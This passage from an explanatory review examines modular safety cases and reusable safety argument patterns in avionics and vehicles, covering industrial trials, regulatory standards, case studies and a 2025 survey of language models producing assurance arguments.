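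Ordinary document control could also undo the savings. If every module cites an exact version of the modules it relies on, revising one means revising all the modules that cite it, and perhaps the modules that cite those. The Safety-Critical Systems Club suggests keeping a separate index of the module versions that make up the current safety case.

### Is safety a property of the parts?

One objection in principle to dividing up a safety case is that safety is a property of the whole system. Rushby illustrates this with Concorde. In normal operation, a tyre affects the rest of the aircraft by carrying its weight on the runway and giving off heat after the wheels retract. An interface between the tyre and the aircraft would list requirements such as strength and durability. But a disintegrating tyre can penetrate the fuel tanks in the wings. The danger depends on where the tanks are, so engineers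 cannot discover it by studying the tyre alone. Rushby concludes that modular certification, in its most general form, is infeasible.

Kelly agrees that safety is not a "sum of parts" and warns that when teams divide the work, each may assume that another is dealing with a particular hazard. He answers this objection by proposing separate modules for interactions. Bate and Kelly similarly distinguish modular reasoning from modular behaviour, since engineers can divide an argument without assuming that the parts of the system behave independently. Fenn and colleagues add that a module about a physical part often contains no safety claim. It may only guarantee certain behaviour, and engineers form the safety argument for the system by joining the modules.

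This reply shows where an argument about interactions belongs, but it does not help anyone identify them. A module on interactions between Concorde's parts would have helped only if someone had thought of tyre debris hitting a fuel tank. A single-document safety case could have missed this too, but dividing the work between a tyre team and a fuel team makes the omission more likely.

Kelly concedes in a footnote to the 2001 report that how far engineers can reason about modules separately depends heavily on how well the system keeps its parts independent. Software on a shared computer is easier to isolate than a tyre because the platform can block many kinds of interference, including some that nobody has predicted. If partitioning works, a faulty application cannot overwrite another's memory or take its processor time. Rushby therefore thinks modular certification may be possible for IMA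 software, even though it is not possible for aircraft parts in general.

With partitioning, a faulty application can cause harm only by sending bad data or by doing its own job badly. Rushby's example is an engine controller that supplies data to the thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's thrust to slow the aircraft. The thrust reverser's designers need to know what the engine controller guarantees when it is working and what it still guarantees after a fault. If the data stops or becomes corrupt, the reverser must respond safely.

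Rushby arranges these guarantees in levels, where level 0 is normal operation and higher numbers are worse. If a component's own faults are no worse than level 1, and its neighbours all provide at least their level 1 guarantees, the component must provide its level 1 guarantee or better. Without this rule, a minor engine fault could make the reverser behave badly, which could make the engine worse, and so on. Each component's argument also relies on assumptions about the other, and Rushby warns that this circular reasoning can be unsound unless handled carefully. Kelly's interface has no separate entry for behaviour after a fault, so module authors have to remember to include it among the public goals.

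## How well has reusing safety arguments worked in practice?

Modular safety cases had a full-scale trial on the mission computer of an aircraft that the UK Ministry of Defence was buying from BAE Systems. The Ministry paid for the trial, and a consortium called the Industrial Avionics Working Group ran it. Its members were BAE Systems, AgustaWestland, General Dynamics UK, GE Aviation and Selex. As Fenn and colleagues explain, the aircraft project wrote a conventional safety case for the computer's software, and the consortium wrote a modular one alongside it. The project could carry on as normal if the new method failed, or switch to the modular version later if the method matured.

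### Paying for the size of the change

The companies had found that, for all but the most trivial changes, the cost of recertifying a system depended on the size and complexity of the whole system. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification. The companies wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change instead. They would then have less reason to certify changes in batches, and improvements could enter service sooner.

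The engineers began by predicting how the system would change. Air crew might ask for new functions, regulators might add requirements, and hardware would become obsolete. There were far too many possible changes to plan for, so they made a shortlist based on factors such as likelihood, size and relevance to safety. They planned to draw the module boundaries so that the shortlisted changes would affect only a few modules.

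The engineers then recorded what each piece of software guaranteed and what it depended on. They matched these up to form what they called a daisy chain, in which one missed dependency can undermine every claim further along. They looked for dependencies by hand, which they thought was adequate for the mission computer, but they thought a higher-risk system would need a more formal method.

The consortium also identified five criteria for deciding whether a modular safety case is worthwhile:

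- **Expected changes.** The savings on later changes have to repay the extra analysis at the start.
- **Reuse.** Using a proven component again can save time and money if the contexts are compatible, but modules general enough to reuse cost more to write and maintain.
- **Modularity of the design.** Engineers need to be able to argue about each part separately, and to show that the parts do not interfere with one another.
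- **Bought-in components.** Suppliers have to provide a module for their component, or at least enough evidence for someone else to write one.
- **Size and complexity.** On a small system, changes may cost too little for the savings to matter.

The trial showed that engineers could write a modular safety case for a real mission computer, but it did not show that this saves money. It covered only software, and only the first stage of the consortium's plan. The savings were supposed to come from incremental certification, in which engineers reassess only the parts that a change affects, but the companies were still developing it. Fenn and colleagues call the cost reduction an assertion. The engineers had also worked backwards from an existing design, and expected larger benefits from choosing the module boundaries earlier.

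The companies do not appear to have published a measured saving since, although the trial was a rare chance to get one. According to *Safety Cases*, managers are unlikely to approve paying for duplicate safety work on one system just for an experiment. Here the Ministry had paid for two safety cases, but Fenn and colleagues do not report what either cost to write or update.

Three of the engineers and researchers who described the trial returned to the subject 13 years later. In *Making Modular Assurance Cases Work Using Structured Assurance Case Metamodel(SACM)*, Fenn, Wei and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that industry has been slow to adopt the approach. They discuss whether a standard data model, which would let organisations exchange parts of their arguments more easily, would help.

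### Working out what a change affects

The consortium published a fuller description of its method in 2012. The method includes a step for assessing the impact of a change, which is the part that matters most for cost. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat point out in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases* (2015) that the worked example gives only the results of this step and does not show how to reach them.

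Jaradat and colleagues tried to fill the gap using a fuel gauge system from the truck manufacturer Scania. If the gauge reads too high, a truck could run out of fuel on the road, and the driver could lose power steering and braking. They labelled each item of evidence with its version and the versions of the software and other inputs it was based on. If a test used version 3.2 of the software and the current version is 3.3, the label shows that the result is out of date.

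Jaradat and colleagues use the example of adding a display of how far the truck can travel before its tank is empty. To free processor time and memory for the display, the engineers would merge the low-fuel warning into the software that estimates the fuel level. Jaradat and colleagues list affected elements in three of the example's five modules. The list looks incomplete because it omits the fuel estimation module, which would take over the warning.

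Jaradat and colleagues examined one hypothetical change to a simplified safety case and did the checks by hand. Their example still shows that a modest new feature can affect more than one module. They had also put the module boundary between two parts that they expected to merge, so the example does not test the consortium's idea of arranging modules around likely changes.

### What regulators accept

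Even if a change stays within one module, the savings depend on how much of the system the regulator wants to re-examine. Rushby wrote in *Compositional Certification* in 2007 that he knew of no stringent regime that endorsed compositional assurance, in which the assurance of a system is based on existing assurance of its components. The obstacle was interactions between components, which regulators dealt with by examining the whole system and looking inside every component. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, certified only aircraft, engines and propellers.

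Rushby mentioned two limited mechanisms: FAA guidance on reusable software components (AC 20-148) and aviation industry guidance on certifying integrated modular avionics (IMA) systems in steps (DO-297 in the United States, ED-124 in Europe). But the initial certification still covered the whole system, and regulators reserved the right to look inside the components.

Conmy and Bate explain in *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering* (2014) that DO-297 lets an authority approve the data about a component, which makes the data easier to reuse, even though only the aircraft or engine receives a certificate. But developers who expect to reuse a component have to describe its limitations and their assumptions about its use in depth during the original project.

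The car industry has a similar arrangement. Under the road vehicle standard ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a "safety element out of context", a general-purpose component that may be used in vehicles the supplier doesn't know about yet. The supplier has to guess how manufacturers will use it and write those assumptions down. Conmy and Bate note that the standard recognises the problem of mismatched assumptions but does not explain how to decide whether a mismatch affects the vehicle's safety.

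Both arrangements help developers reuse evidence about a part, but someone still has to argue that the part is safe in each new aircraft or car. The mistakes from the previous section, such as overlooking a controller's delay or a third application's need for processor time, occur in that argument.

Demand for reusable parts has continued. LDRA (2025), a company that sells software testing tools and has a commercial interest in this trend, reports that some aerospace and defence organisations now require modular designs. It also names DO-297 among the standards that promote modular and reusable software. However, a customer's demand for interchangeable software does not oblige a regulator to accept a ready-made safety argument for it.

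### Two trials of software patterns

The most detailed evidence here on reusing patterns comes from two case studies by Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues in *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (2011). Hawkins and Kelly took part in the studies and had also written the patterns. The team wanted to know whether the patterns were easy to use, suited different kinds of software, kept the argument focused on hazards, and made it easy to judge whether an argument was sufficient.

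One study was about the Wildcat, a prototype all-terrain vehicle from BAE Systems that drives itself along a route marked by GPS. If it loses the GPS signal, it can estimate its position from motion sensors, but the error grows over time and the vehicle may hit something. The researchers had a requirement that the vehicle keep to its last good path until the signal returns. To use the pattern, they needed to state how the software could contribute to a hazard, but the requirement did not mention a hazard or specify whether hardware or software would keep the vehicle on its path. The researchers had to work out that the hazard was a collision with a stationary object, and that the software could contribute by failing to plan a safe path without GPS.

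The other study was about an aircraft system with two main software components, a controller and a safety monitor. The monitor blocked any critical output that would break a set of safety rules. The patterns call for direct evidence, at each level of the design, that the software obeys these rules. The developers had planned system tests and an analysis of the source code. Between those two levels, they planned to test the monitor's individual units against the design specification, but there was no evidence that this specification correctly captured the safety rules. If it did not, the monitor could allow a dangerous output even if its units passed every test.

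The patterns also drew attention to new failures that each level of the design might introduce. The developers had looked for these only in the overall architecture, and not very systematically. They said that much of their effort went into general quality work that addressed no particular hazard.

These findings are useful, especially because both systems were at an early stage, when problems are cheaper to fix. But no other team worked on the same systems without the patterns, so it is unclear whether an experienced reviewer would have found the same gaps without them. The vehicle study covered one aspect of one hazard and stopped before adding evidence, so it did not test whether the patterns help engineers choose good evidence.

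Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the patterns are fairly easy to understand, because the researchers in the vehicle study found them relatively easy to apply despite never having used them before. However, those researchers were confused at first about what counted as a software contribution, and Hawkins's team asks for clearer guidance on filling in the patterns, particularly for large systems.

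According to *Safety Cases*, which Hawkins co-wrote, people have reported very little reuse of patterns, particularly between organisations, mainly because so few publish their experiences. Companies may be using them privately. Some developers are packaging patterns with the kind of help that Hawkins and colleagues wanted. For example, Wagner and Carlan (2024), of the company Edge Case Research, describe a framework for autonomous vehicles that combines an argument template with guidance on expanding it, templates for evidence, process definitions and checklists.

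The evidence for safety cases in general is weak too. *Safety Cases* describes a literature of mostly interviews, reviews and accounts of individual projects, with little systematic testing. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a method works. This weak evidence makes the extra benefit of a pattern or module even harder to measure, though it does not mean that safety cases are useless.

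### Do templates encourage box-filling?

Engineers may fill in a pattern's blanks without thinking about whether the argument is true. People can treat a safety case as paperwork even without a template. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Those responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and the work had become a box-ticking exercise. The review was not about GSN patterns, but a template could make this kind of paperwork quicker to produce and more convincing.

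Confirmation bias is a related problem. A pattern starts with the conclusion that the system is safe, which may lead engineers to look for evidence that supports it and overlook evidence against it. *Safety Cases* treats this as a credible objection to safety cases of any kind.

Kelly and McDermid's answer is the text that accompanies the pattern's diagram, which describes the pattern's limits of use and lists the work that remains. This text can help only engineers who read it. The Wildcat study gives the answer some support, because trying to fill in a blank made the researchers notice that they had not identified the software's contribution to the hazard. But they were evaluating the patterns, so they had good reason to think carefully about what belonged in the blank. An engineer with a deadline could have pasted in the original requirement about keeping to the last good path, and the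 diagram would have looked complete.

*Safety Cases* suggests watching engineers at work to find out how much safety cases help by improving engineers' understanding of their systems. If much of the benefit comes from that understanding, a tool that makes the argument quicker to write could also make the argument less useful.

### Can language models fill in the patterns?

Some researchers hope that language models can take over part of this work. The FAA's roadmap for AI safety suggests that AI could generate certification documents automatically. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) checked whether such proposals had any scientific basis.

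They found 14 works. In seven, the proposal was to have models write arguments or parts of them. Six were about finding "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt an argument, and four were about translating parts of an argument into a formal language. Eight of the 14 included a test of how well the approach worked, using one or more of these methods:

| Test | What the researchers did | Main weakness |
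|---|---|---|
| Knowledge quiz | Asked about the notation; one group used 13 factual questions and 6 requests for examples | The answers are in online manuals |
| Replication | Compared the model's output with an argument or list of defeaters written by people | The human version may not be a good standard |
| Comparison | Used the same kind of scoring to rank models or prompts | The best model may still not be good enough |

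In one replication test, a model looked for defeaters of 58 claims in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Human assessors compared the results with the existing defeaters and rated each one a complete match, a partial match or no match. The model completely identified more than half of the existing defeaters.

An argument can match a reference argument and still be unsound. Suppose the reference is the factory gate argument from earlier, which omits the controller's delay. A model that reproduced it exactly would get full marks despite repeating the mistake, while one that improved the argument by adding a goal about the delay could lose marks for not matching.

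Graydon and Lehman also point out that the human examples came out before the models' training data ended, so the models may have been repeating what they had already seen. Most of the examples were small ones from academic papers and lacked much of the detail that real certification requires. Graydon and Lehman found no evidence of an ability that would extend to full safety arguments in any field.

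Language models have improved greatly since the May 2025 survey, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do. Its criticism of the tests still applies, because they score a model on how closely its output matches a reference that may itself be wrong.

Graydon and Lehman also say that nobody knows how well engineers check a model's argument, which is a different job from writing one. An engineer may be tempted to approve a fluent argument without working through it. Using a model could also save little effort, since most of the work in a safety argument is thinking rather than typing.

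They suggest that if language models are useful because they have absorbed common patterns of argument, engineers could instead use those patterns directly, along with checklists of common defeaters. A fair trial would therefore compare an engineer supervising a language model with an engineer using a good pattern catalogue, and judge whether the resulting arguments are sound.
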